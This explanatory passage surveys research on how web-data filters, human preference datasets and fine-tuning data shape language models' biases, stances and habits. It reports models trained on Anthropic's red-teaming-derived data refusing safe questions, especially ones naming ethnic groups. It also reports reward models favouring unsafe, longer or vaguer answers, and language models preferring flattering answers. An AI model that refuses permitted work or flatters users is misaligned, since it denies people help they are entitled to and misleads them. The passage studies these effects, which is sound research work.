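Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most. That holds for the word list and the toxicity classifier, but the two quality filters, which removed far more text overall, removed more mentions of men than of women. The test also covers only text about people, and a corpus can include many articles about Nigerian women but almost none written by them.

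### What has changed in recent corpora

The web filters behind Olmo 3 differ from C4's in several ways. Ettinger and colleagues removed adult content by blocking the web addresses of known sites, so a medical page wasn't removed just for mentioning sex. As examples of good text, they used WildChat, two other collections of conversations and instructions for chatbots (UltraChat and OpenHermes), and ELI5, a set of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. These replaced the encyclopaedia articles and books used in earlier filtering. The counterexamples were ordinary web pages.

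The Olmo team also ranks pages only against others on the same topic. Its software sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as politics or software development, and divides each topic into 20 bands by quality. In one example from the paper, the filter removes the lowest-quality 40% of pages. Ranking within topics prevents the problem Gururangan and colleagues found, where election articles outscored food articles because of their subject. It doesn't help writers whose style differs from the texts used as examples of quality.

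The team decided separately how much of each topic to include. It trained many small models on different mixtures, tested them on tasks such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and chose the mixture it predicted would do best. That mixture greatly increased the share of science and software. Together, selecting for quality and topic discarded about two thirds of the web documents left after deduplication, whereas C4's word list had discarded 8%.

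Other developers have changed their filters for similar reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how widely used rules of thumb about a page's form, at their standard settings, removed a lot of good technical writing. Beam's developers now set separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English. They noticed the problem in the kind of text they cared most about, but a developer who never checks how the rules affect dialect writing or personal blogs would have no reason to adjust them for those kinds of text.

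Developers also sometimes use one filter in place of another. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, reports applying a toxicity filter to much of the training data but not to two popular English corpora, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu. It treats these as already filtered because a classifier selected their pages for educational content. Both corpora were built with the same classifier, so any bias in what it counts as educational affects every model trained on either one.

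### Checking a filter

Each of these filters encodes a value judgement. Someone decided that a single listed word is enough to remove a document, that good writing resembles Wikipedia or a chatbot's answer, or that the amount of political text should be set by what raises a mathematics score. Such judgements are unavoidable, since no one can train on everything, but readers can't see them in the finished corpus because it holds no trace of the missing pages.

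Outsiders can measure a filter's effect only if they have the removed text or the filter itself. Dodge and colleagues could study C4's word list because Google had published its scripts, although running them cost thousands of dollars. They then released three versions of the corpus so that others would not have to pay again. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's filter, so the school newspaper results strictly apply to a replica. The Olmo team has published its quality classifier, and anyone can run it on text of their choice. (Gururangan and colleagues did not release their newspaper articles, partly because many of the writers are minors, so an outsider repeating that test would need to collect new ones.)

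This openness is now unusual. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less willing to share their filters and more likely to describe them in general terms. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" that remove harmful or low-quality content, without defining either. Publishing the rules may not be enough when the source is private. Part of Beam's web data comes from commercial providers, and outsiders without the original pages can't see what the rules removed.

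### The costs of leaving text in

Developers still have good reasons to filter, despite the problems these audits found. Before the word list was applied, C4's other filters had reduced 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion, and much of what they removed was menus, code and placeholder text. Some other web text is hateful or pornographic, and a model trained on it can reproduce it. Developers can also filter to shape a model's behaviour, for instance by removing text about AI.

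In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences from Common Crawl, decide whether to remove each one, and describe the harm of keeping it and of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged. The toxicity classifier from Dolma, the predecessor of Olmo 3's corpus, had flagged one of these sentences, which explained how doctors examine warts. The students also wanted to remove some sentences that all four filters had passed, including advertisements that treated sex workers as objects.

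The 88.5% figure can't be applied to filtered text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and two students can't represent everyone whom a filter affects. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. This suggests that the word list accounts for an unusually large part of the filtering of text about transgender people, but it doesn't establish how often filters remove such text overall.

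### Does the skew reach the model?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns data rather than model behaviour. Dodge and colleagues took a first step towards linking the two by testing UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that required a choice between people from two ethnic groups, for example by asking which of two women was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good qualities and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The two findings are consistent, but Dodge and colleagues say they did not show a causal link. UnifiedQA had also been trained further on other data, which could have contributed to the result.

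The evidence for image models is stronger because it covers many associations at once. Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", and calculated the share of women among LAION-400M pictures with each word in the caption. They then measured whether a CLIP model trained on the dataset linked each word more closely with pictures of women or of men. In a linear fit, the share of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's associations, depending on the test pictures. It explained about 64% for two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a related LAION dataset.

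These percentages measure how well a simple count predicts the model's associations, not how much of those associations comes from the data and how much from the model. The remainder may also come from the data, through less direct patterns such as words that often occur together. The researchers didn't change the pictures of sailors and retrain the model, which would have tested the cause directly. Their results on race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the relevant words with people who weren't white. The study therefore doesn't show that the skew in crime-related captions changed the models. Girrbach and colleagues do, however, cite later work by Birhane's group in which larger datasets made models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals.

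Experiments that retrain a model on differently filtered data give the most direct evidence of how filters affect its behaviour. Stranisci and colleagues cite one by Longpre and colleagues (2024), who found that removing toxic text before pretraining made models produce less unsafe text but also score lower on benchmarks. Stranisci and Hardmeier note that those models also became worse at recognising toxic text. These tests measured harmful output and skill, but not which side a model takes on a contested question.

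## What do human preference datasets actually reward?

Preference datasets affect a model's values more directly than web text does, because every label marks one answer as better than another. But a label doesn't record why the annotator preferred that answer, or whether either answer was good. These omissions can affect many models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues, 2025) counted more than 200 models trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and more than 1,000 papers that cite it.

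### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate tasks for crowdworkers. For the helpful data, workers asked a model for help with questions, documents or plans, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the harmless data, they did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour such as planning a bank robbery or using toxic language, and at each turn chose the more harmful answer. In the published files, "chosen" marks the less harmful answer, which is the one workers did not pick.

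Anthropic gave the workers no definition of harm. Bai and colleagues explain that they wanted to test training techniques, not to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, so they mostly let workers interpret the words as they saw fit. They also expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are hard to turn into rules. This is a reasonable choice for an experiment on training methods. It is harder to defend for a general safety resource, which is how some later developers used the dataset. (A later section covers what its data card tells them.)

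Because red-teaming workers followed instructions to pick the more harmful answer at every turn, their conversations got worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues wanted to explore bad behaviour thoroughly but warned that such data is "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior".

### What the "harmless" answers contain

The harmlessness part makes up about 27% of the dataset, or about 42,000 pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted its prompts into ten topics, including theft, drugs, violence, privacy and racist language. Another topic, "irrelevant", covered prompts such as a question about the noises dinosaurs made. Workers asked about everything from alphabet soup to violent crimes, but the data doesn't label prompts by severity.

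The team then read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, and applied them by hand to a random sample of 4,200 answers that the dataset lists as chosen:

| Category | What the answer does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to respond properly, for example by repeating the question or not understanding it | 44.5% |
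| Harmful | Goes along with the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective asks about pinning a murder on a homeless man. One answer suggests also accusing him of an earlier killing. The other, which the dataset treats as the harmless option, asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. Annotators could only pick the less bad of two bad answers, which Chehbouni and colleagues call an illusion of choice. The worker who compared these two may have followed the instructions perfectly, so this isn't a label error in the sense used earlier. The problem arises when a developer reads "less harmful" as "harmless".

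The damage such a pair does depends on the training method. A reward model learns only the gap between the two answers' scores. But developers often begin by training a model to imitate the chosen answers, which teaches it to produce the answer about homeless friends and makes no use of the even worse alternative.

A clearer definition of harm might not have changed these proportions much. Annotators for BeaverTails, a similar dataset with more than 300,000 pairs, checked each answer against 14 categories of harm before ranking the answers. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, 45% of the preferred answers were still harmful, about the same share as in Anthropic's data. If both answers in a pair are harmful, the preferred one will be harmful however clearly harm is defined. However, BeaverTails records the safety judgement separately from the ranking, so a developer can find these pairs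 and remove them.

The audit's labels are also uncertain. The annotators were the paper's authors, and each conversation in the main sample had only one annotator. When the team labelled 400 conversations a second time, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50. Given how common each category was, this implies the two sets of labels matched for roughly 70% of conversations. In one disputed conversation, the model's response expressed a preference for the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, which one annotator considered harmful and another acceptable. The share of conversations in each category barely changed, so these shares are more reliable than the label on any single conversation.

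The team labelled only the chosen answers, so the 44.5% figure alone cannot show whether the dataset rewards unhelpfulness. If the rejected answers were unhelpful just as often, the preferences would not reward it. Testing what the data teaches requires either comparing the chosen and rejected answers or training a model on the data.

### What three small models learned

Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on the dataset. They picked older models without extensive safety training so that any habit of refusing would have to come from the new data. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen answers, then trained it on the pairs with DPO (β = 0.1).

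The team trained three versions of each model: one on only the helpful part of the dataset, one on the full dataset, and one on a filtered version that excluded every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "older". The filter removed about 4% of the training pairs.

They then ran XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films. The versions trained only on helpful pairs refused almost nothing, and at most 1.4% of unsafe prompts. The other versions refused much more often:

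| Model | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, filtered data | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The dataset did teach the models something about safety, since all of them refused unsafe prompts far more often than safe ones. In another test, GPT-2 continued toxic passages, with 25 attempts at each. The version trained on helpful pairs produced something toxic at least once for 54% of the passages, while the version trained on the full dataset did so for 16%.

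Many of the refusals look more like confusion than caution. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from the GPT-2 version trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% for the helpful-only version. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia version trained on the full dataset apologised and said it didn't understand the question. One would expect such answers from models that had imitated thousands of unhelpful ones.

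The refusal rate also depended on which group a question mentioned. In a second test, the researchers took 25 safe and 25 unsafe questions about discrimination and rewrote each one once for each of the 50 identity terms. On the safe questions, the GPT-2 version trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The questions were otherwise the same, so the gap must come from the terms.

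A likely source is the uneven use of these terms in the dataset. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where workers tried to provoke the model, while "young" and "old" appear more often in the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues report that refusal rates broadly follow this pattern. Training on the filtered data lowered the refusal rate for almost every term, which supports the idea that the models had learned to associate the terms themselves with harm.

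The filter doesn't repair the dataset, and the team says they never intended it to. On XSTest, it reduced GPT-2's refusals of unsafe prompts by about as much as its refusals of safe ones, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. The experiment also had no control with a random 4% of pairs removed, which would have shown how much refusal rates vary between training runs even without the filter.

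These numbers may also be inaccurate because the team counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "i am a computer program" as a refusal. That includes confused apologies and misses refusals in unusual words. The models are also tiny by current standards. Bai and colleagues had found that larger reward models were better at handling helpfulness and harmlessness together, so a current model might learn a less crude rule from the same pairs. The gap between 92% and 20% shows how this dataset can affect a model, but it isn't an estimate of how current assistants behave.

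### Is safety bound to cost helpfulness?

Anthropic had already seen a similar problem in its own assistant, which was much larger than the models in the audit. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions and, after an objectionable request, could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. This is better evidence of what the labels rewarded than the 44.5% figure, because it comes from people who had both the full data and the models trained on it.

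Their solution was to stop using human labels for harm, though they kept them for helpfulness. They wrote roughly ten principles in plain language and had a model use one of them to choose the better of two answers. One reason was transparency. They argue that even when a developer publishes tens of thousands of labels, people can learn little from them about the aims of training, because no one can summarise so much information.

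This history bears on the common belief that making a model safer must make it less helpful. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that reward models trained mainly for either helpfulness or safety did much worse than chance on the other. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite this work and found that about half mention the trade-off or describe it as a consequence of safety. They argue that some of the trade-off comes from vague goals and poor data instead.

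They are probably right that some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable, because an assistant can't both explain how to kill someone and refuse to. But refusing a harmless question because it mentions African Americans makes nobody safer. The models that Anthropic trained with written principles were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, which suggests that the trade-off depends on the training data. In that comparison, Anthropic told the people judging the models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, an instruction the original red-teamers did not have.

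### How to find out what the labels reward

Reading 4,200 conversations is slow, and readers find only the kinds of problem they think to look for. Movva and colleagues' method, What's In My Human Feedback, searches for differences between the two answers in each pair and tests which differences predict the annotators' choices.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The method then subtracts the list for answer B from the list for answer A to represent how the two answers differ.

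Next, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a set of 32 features. It can use only four features per pair on average, so each feature has to capture a kind of difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

At this point the features are only numbers, so GPT-5 names them. It reads five pairs with high values for a feature and describes what sets the two answers apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its judgements don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

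Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the labels:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and the regression estimates α, β and γ from the data. (This β is not the penalty in preference optimization.) Both z and ℓ are measured in standard deviations. If α is 0, β is 0.5 and the answers are equally long, raising z from 0 to 1 raises the chance that the annotator picks A from 50% to about 62%. The length term keeps the regression from attributing the effect of length to a feature such as "gives detailed explanations".

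The formula also shows why a dataset can't measure a preference on which its paired answers never differ, as in the earlier example of cars in cities. Suppose people ask about marriage, raising children and death, and both answers in every pair take a secular view. The feature "secular rather than traditional" then has z = 0, so β × z is zero and every value of β fits the labels equally well. A devout annotator and a committed atheist could produce the same labels. A model trained on this data will still lean one way or the other, but because of its earlier training or some other feature that the labels happen to reward.

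### The same instructions, different measurements

Two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, show this happening in practice. Annotators for both received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted for four answers with "diverse values".

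In PRISM, the answers differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Annotators preferred substantive information about abortion and neutral discussion of religion. They disliked answers that asserted definite opinions, and disliked refusals to express any view even more. A model trained on PRISM can therefore learn how to handle a contested subject, but it probably can't learn much about which side to take, because none of the 23 features the method labeled in the dataset describes taking a particular side.

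The answers in Community Alignment differ more in content. One of its features is "promotes traditional, cautious choices that respect authority", which is close to the secular and traditional example. Answers with this feature won 17 percentage points more often than answers without it, and the strength of the preference varied between countries. A developer could have checked whether the answers differed in features like this one before paying for labels, since the first three steps of the method don't use labels.

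### Seven datasets, several attitudes to refusal

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Some preferences were common across them. Annotators generally liked direct, relevant answers and structured formatting such as lists. On many other features the datasets disagreed, and the disagreement about refusals was especially sharp:

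| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | +10 |
| Helpful and Harmless | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |

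LMArena is a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for one. Voters' strongest preference was against refusals. In the pairs where refusal was most pronounced, researchers found that models correctly refusing toxic requests lost to models that wrote something unsafe. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions also lost more often, even after the researchers removed every pair in which either model refused.

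The annotators' situations probably explain much of the difference between LMArena and Anthropic's dataset. A visitor who asks LMArena for a sexual story usually wants one and votes accordingly. A red-teamer who typed the same request for Anthropic was trying to find and mark harmful answers. The same person, with the same values, could give opposite labels in the two settings. A preference dataset therefore records how people judged answers during a particular task, which may differ from what they would want from an assistant in general.

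Developers often combine several of these datasets. If a reward model is trained on both LMArena and PKU-SafeRLHF, refusals lose in the first and win in the second, and standard training doesn't identify which dataset a pair came from. The two preferences might cancel out, or the larger dataset might prevail. Flippant jokes create a smaller conflict of the same kind, since they raise an answer's chances on LMArena and Reddit and lower them in Anthropic's data.

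Even when most annotators in a dataset share a preference, a minority can hold the opposite one. Annotators in Community Alignment most strongly disliked answers written in paragraphs instead of lists, which won 48 percentage points less often. Yet the researchers estimate that 18% of the annotators preferred paragraphs. They suggest letting users adjust low-risk features such as formatting, but not political ones, because political personalisation could create echo chambers.

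Across Anthropic's whole dataset, answers that deflected or expressed uncertainty won 14 points less often. This seems to contradict Anthropic's account of evasiveness, probably because the analysis pooled both parts of the dataset. The helpful part is nearly three times as large as the other, and evasive answers are worse there, though they may be better when someone asks for harmful advice.

The method also explains this dataset less well than the others, so the features it lists only partly describe what the dataset's labels reward. A regression on the named features alone achieved 30% of a reward model's improvement over guessing on Anthropic's data, compared with 93% on LMArena. This may be partly because the method ignores the prompt. When the researchers added information about how prompts and answers interact, predictions improved more for Anthropic's data than on average.

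### Correlates and causes

A feature can predict annotators' choices without influencing them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, probably because they were off the point. In the examples, people had asked how to build a website or what to wear to a formal event, and one of the answers talked about renewable energy or second-hand clothes. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left-leaning or centrist.

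The distinction matters for understanding the annotators, but a model trained on these pairs may not learn it. The model might learn to avoid mentioning sustainability even when a user asks about heating a house, where it is relevant. A developer who finds such a correlation knows what to test for and can add pairs in which the answer about sustainability is the better one.

### Changing a thousand labels

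To test whether the refusal feature matters in training, Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which it was most pronounced and reversed their labels, so that the refusal was preferred. They trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models pick the best answer. Reversing the labels raised accuracy on the safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had consistently favoured unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

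This is stronger evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed one property of the data and retrained the model. It also shows that a small share of the labels can matter, since the two LMArena releases they used contain roughly 240,000 comparisons before filtering. But the corrected model still failed on more than half of the safety questions, and the experiment measured a reward model's scores, not the behaviour of an assistant trained against it. Running XSTest on such an assistant would show whether the new labels also bring back refusals of safe prompts.

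The original labels recorded what visitors wanted, so they were not mistakes either. Many developers would also reverse them, but doing so is a value judgement that anyone who publishes a corrected dataset should state.

The same pairs also affect model rankings, because LMArena ranks models using its votes. Reversing the 1,000 labels moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

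### Sorting preferences by a fixed list of values

A more traditional approach is to decide in advance which values to look for. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields for work on human values and condensed it into seven categories. Five annotators used these categories to label 6,501 items from Anthropic's dataset, after reaching high agreement (0.85, where 1 is perfect) on a trial set. The team then trained a classifier on the labels and ran it on the whole dataset and on two others, WebGPT Comparisons and Alpaca GPT-4.

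In all three datasets, the classifier found far more content about acquiring knowledge than about how people should treat each other. In WebGPT Comparisons, 78% of items fell under "wisdom and knowledge" and 0.04% under "justice and human and animal rights". Anthropic's dataset had the highest share for justice and rights, at 1.76%. Obi and colleagues argue that a model can't learn the full range of a value from so few examples, and that this could matter if someone uses the model in law enforcement or medicine.

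But these figures show little about what the labels reward. In Anthropic's data, the classifier assigned 33.84% of chosen items and 33.71% of rejected items to wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of each to justice and rights. Shares this similar can't explain why annotators picked one answer over the other.

The similarity is expected because the two conversations in a pair are identical until the final answer. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens of each item, and the shared part averages about 155 tokens, according to the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues. If the classifier read from the beginning, as such programs usually do, it often stopped before the answers that differed. For WebGPT Comparisons, the team classified only the first of the two answers, whether or not raters had preferred it.

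The categories also describe the topic of a conversation, not the position the answer takes. In one conversation that Obi and colleagues placed under "civility and tolerance", a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women. The chosen answer goes along with the idea and proposes changing the definition of a woman. The researchers give this as an example of an unethical chosen answer, but it still counts towards the total for civility and tolerance.

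A fixed list still has advantages. It applies the same categories to every dataset, so the results are easy to compare, and it can show that a subject is nearly absent. A method that learns its features from the data can't easily show this, because nothing in the data would lead it to produce a feature for something that never appears. But someone who starts from philosophy journals is unlikely to include "uses lists" or "refuses the request", which were among the strongest preferences in the data.

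The two approaches can be combined. To compare attitudes across five of their datasets, Movva and colleagues drew up a common list of features and had a language model judge, for 10,000 pairs of answers per dataset, which answer showed more of each feature. They then related those judgements to the labels as before. Someone could do the same with the seven values in *Value Imprint*, asking, for example, which answer shows more concern for justice instead of whether the conversation is about justice. The labels would then show whether annotators favoured each value, except where the paired answers seldom differ on it.

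## How do small skews in fine-tuning data become a model's preferences?

Supervised fine-tuning data has no labels ranking one answer above another, but the example answers can still give a model a preference, even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

### Two sets of examples, two sets of stances

Bhatia and colleagues looked for this effect by recording models' stances throughout training instead of only at the end. They fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on WildChat and on Alpaca. Alpaca contains about 52,000 tasks and answers that text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, generated from 175 human-written examples. The makers of both datasets wanted to help models follow instructions, not to teach them political views.

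At regular intervals, the team put its 550 contested questions to each model and measured how far the average probability of each stance had moved. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral stance by 38 percentage points. This took about 9% of the training run, but the team first saved a copy of the model close to that point, so the change may have been faster. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 1 point and that of a supportive stance by 15. WildChat also made models more neutral on the other topics, while Alpaca made them more supportive.

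The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. When the team searched each dataset for material similar to the test questions, it classified 72.3% of the WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive. It then read a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples more closely and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. These figures suggest that refusals make up about 45% of WildChat's material on contested topics. A model that scores as neutral after training on WildChat may therefore have learned mainly to decline the question.

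Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat is neutral because GPT-3.5 wrote its answers and often refused such questions. If they are right, the name of the model that wrote the answers is one of the most useful facts a dataset's record can contain. But their evidence is indirect, because the two datasets also differ in prompts, and WildChat is more than five times as large. A direct test would keep the prompts the same and change only the model that answers them. Much of the material for this test already exists, since the Olmo team replaced GPT-3.5's answers with GPT-4.1's in its own fine-tuning data.

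Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning matters as much in a large commercial model. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), an informal research update from a team at Google DeepMind, reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and it does not claim that the same is true of other model families. In a follow-up, the team writes that filtering out the examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly, so removing a trait may be harder than finding the stage that produced it.

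### Why ordinary preference data changed less

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned models on about 61,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They compared DPO with PPO and SimPO. PPO trains a separate reward model and then adjusts the assistant to score well on it. SimPO trains directly on the pairs, as DPO does, but it uses no reference model, and its training signal weakens once the preferred answer is more likely than the other by a set margin.

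They conclude that preference optimization caused "minimal to no" change in stances. That fits their results on abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 with UltraFeedback. But UltraFeedback raised support for climate action by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, both more than the 0.15 that Alpaca added on immigration. Preference optimization therefore changed some stances, though less than WildChat did.

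They think the changes were small because the two answers in a pair usually take the same side. They estimated the stance of each chosen and rejected answer, and the two stances were very close for most pairs in both datasets. The answers differed more in length, tone and style. In Movva and colleagues' terms, stance was barely a measurable preference in either dataset.

To test the explanation, the team built a dataset in which the two answers do take opposite sides. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts drawn from the same two preference datasets. One version of the new data marked the supportive answers as preferred, and another reversed every label. The table gives the resulting change in the preferred stance for the smallest Llama model, after fine-tuning on WildChat:

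| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

With DPO, fewer than 10,000 pairs shifted the model's stances much more than 61,000 ordinary pairs had. This is good evidence that the earlier stability came from the data, at least for DPO. It also means that the size of a preference dataset is a poor predictor of its effect on a model's stances.

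The differences between the algorithms are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues argue that PPO keeps a model near its starting point because it penalises movement away from the reference model. But DPO includes the same penalty, and in theory both methods lead to the same best model. They also used a weaker penalty for PPO (0.05) than for DPO (0.1), which should have let PPO move the model further. A more likely cause is that the PPO runs stopped well short of the theoretical best model. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 20 times higher for DPO than for the other two methods.

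PPO did not always leave stances alone, either. In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, data that preferred opposing answers raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 with PPO, compared with 0.26 with DPO. (The paper prints identical changes for the Llama and Qwen models in this test, so the figures for at least one of them must be wrong.)

The paper also claims that DPO strengthens a stance the model already leans towards but only partly installs one it seldom takes. The immigration results slightly support this. On abortion, the model moved almost as far in one direction as in the other, from a mostly neutral starting point. A developer would have to measure how a given recipe changes a model's stances, since neither the algorithm's name nor its theory predicts these numbers well.

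### From a majority of labels to a habit

Two answers that take the same position on immigration can still differ in form. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that might make an answer more likely to be preferred without making it better: length, structure (such as a numbered list), jargon, flattery and vagueness. They examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which developers had used to train several popular reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

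An idealised example shows what training can do with a majority of this size. Suppose people prefer the structured answer 65.5% of the time, whatever else the two answers contain. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these labels gives structure a bonus of

ln(0.655 / 0.345) = 0.64

Suppose also that the fine-tuned model structures half of its answers. With β = 1, the best model under the new reward structures 65.5% of its answers, the same share as in the labels. With β = 0.5, the share is 78%. With β = 0.1, the value that Bhatia and colleagues used for DPO, it is 99.8%, so the model almost never writes a plain answer even though about a third of the labels went to plain answers.

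A rare habit can become common in the same way. If the fine-tuned model structures only 5% of its answers, the same bonus raises the share to 9% with β = 1 and to 97% with β = 0.1.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version, which also covers answers that vary in other ways. For a given prompt, the share of answers with some feature changes by

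p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the feature's share before this training, and m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over answers that have the feature, where r is an answer's reward. m₀ is the same average over answers without the feature, and Z is the average over all answers. If the model always or never shows the feature, p(1 − p) is zero and the feature's share doesn't change. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can dominate the averages, so a feature can spread even if answers that have it earn lower rewards on average.

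These results describe the best possible model, but actual training may stop far from it. In their DPO runs, Bhatia and colleagues found that a smaller β came with smaller changes in stance, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The 65.5% figure may also overstate people's preference for structure itself, because the structured answers in Skywork may also have had better content.

### Do reward models exaggerate their data?

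Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, to separate that feature from everything that usually comes with it. For example, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The team compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people and four reward models trained on Skywork data judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

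On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, a slight dislike, and +0.36 with the models' choices. The five features behaved quite differently, so these averages do not show that reward models exaggerate all of them.

Structure shows the least exaggeration. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, far above the 65.5% in their training labels, but people in the same test chose it about as often as the models did. We should also expect a high rate from a reward model that has learned its data perfectly, because the test records only which answer scores higher. If structure adds 0.64 to an answer's score and nothing else differs, the structured answer scores higher every time, even though the model still predicts a 65.5% chance that a person would choose it.

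Reward models and people differed most clearly on length. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. The correlation between preference and length was +0.67 for the models and −0.09 for people. Yet Bharadwaj and colleagues report that length correlated with the training labels in Skywork about as weakly as it did in their own test. The models may have picked up the preference from the language models they started from, or from some other feature common to long answers in Skywork.

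The reward models had almost no preference about jargon. They chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, roughly what one would expect from training labels that split 54 to 46. When jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the version with it only 20.9% of the time. The models seem to have learned their data fairly well, but the data poorly reflected what people want. Reward models also favored vague answers much more than people did.

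The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged the answers directly, preferred the flattering one about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. Models like these now supply many of the labels in public preference datasets, so documentation that lists only "preference labels" omits whether people or models produced them, which could matter a great deal.

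### Repairing the labels with new examples

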